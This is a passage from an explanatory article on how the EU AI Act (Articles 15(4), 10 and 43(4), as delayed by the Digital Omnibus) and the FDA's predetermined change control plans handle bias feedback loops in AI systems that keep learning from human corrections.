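Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must address any such loops with suitable countermeasures.

This duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 15. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

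Many of the models discussed so far will fall outside the rule even then. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but not ordinary content moderation, and it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. For health insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing, which may not include decisions on individual claims.

For systems that do qualify, the meaning of "continue to learn" is unclear. A model that updates itself after every correction clearly continues to learn. A company that retrains its model twice a year and releases each version separately could argue that its model doesn't learn while in use, although the examples of repeated retraining show that the feedback loop can be just as harmful. Article 10 partly fills this gap because it applies whether or not a system continues to learn. It requires developers of high-risk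 systems to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

The Act also leaves the choice of countermeasures open. Article 15(4) doesn't require random audits, blind review or a test set built independently of corrections, and it sets no limit on how much bias may remain. An operator could reasonably cite any of these methods as evidence that it had addressed the feedback loop. It is less clear whether a regulator would accept a test on held-out appeals, and there is no enforcement record yet.

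### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to apply to the agency again, which would make frequent retraining impractical. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

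The agency's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In the second part, the manufacturer explains how it will collect new data, retrain the model and evaluate the result, and sets the performance the new version must reach. A company that wanted to retrain an X-ray model on radiologists' overrides would have to explain where the correct answers come from and how it keeps test data separate from training data. If the new version missed the target, the company couldn't release it under the plan.

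This makes the manufacturer commit to a test before seeing the results. The EU's AI Act has a similar but less specific rule. Under Article 43(4), changes to a learning system don't trigger a new assessment if the developer planned and documented them at the first one.

The FDA's guidance only makes recommendations, though, and it doesn't define when an override is good enough to use as a label. It also covers only software that counts as a medical device. Some decision support falls outside that definition if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so a system that learns from overrides of its drug advice might not need a plan at all. If software does have a plan, the FDA reviews the update method in advance and doesn't approve each update. If the plan allows the company to test new versions on cases that doctors chose to override, every update could pass without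 anyone measuring the errors that doctors overlook.
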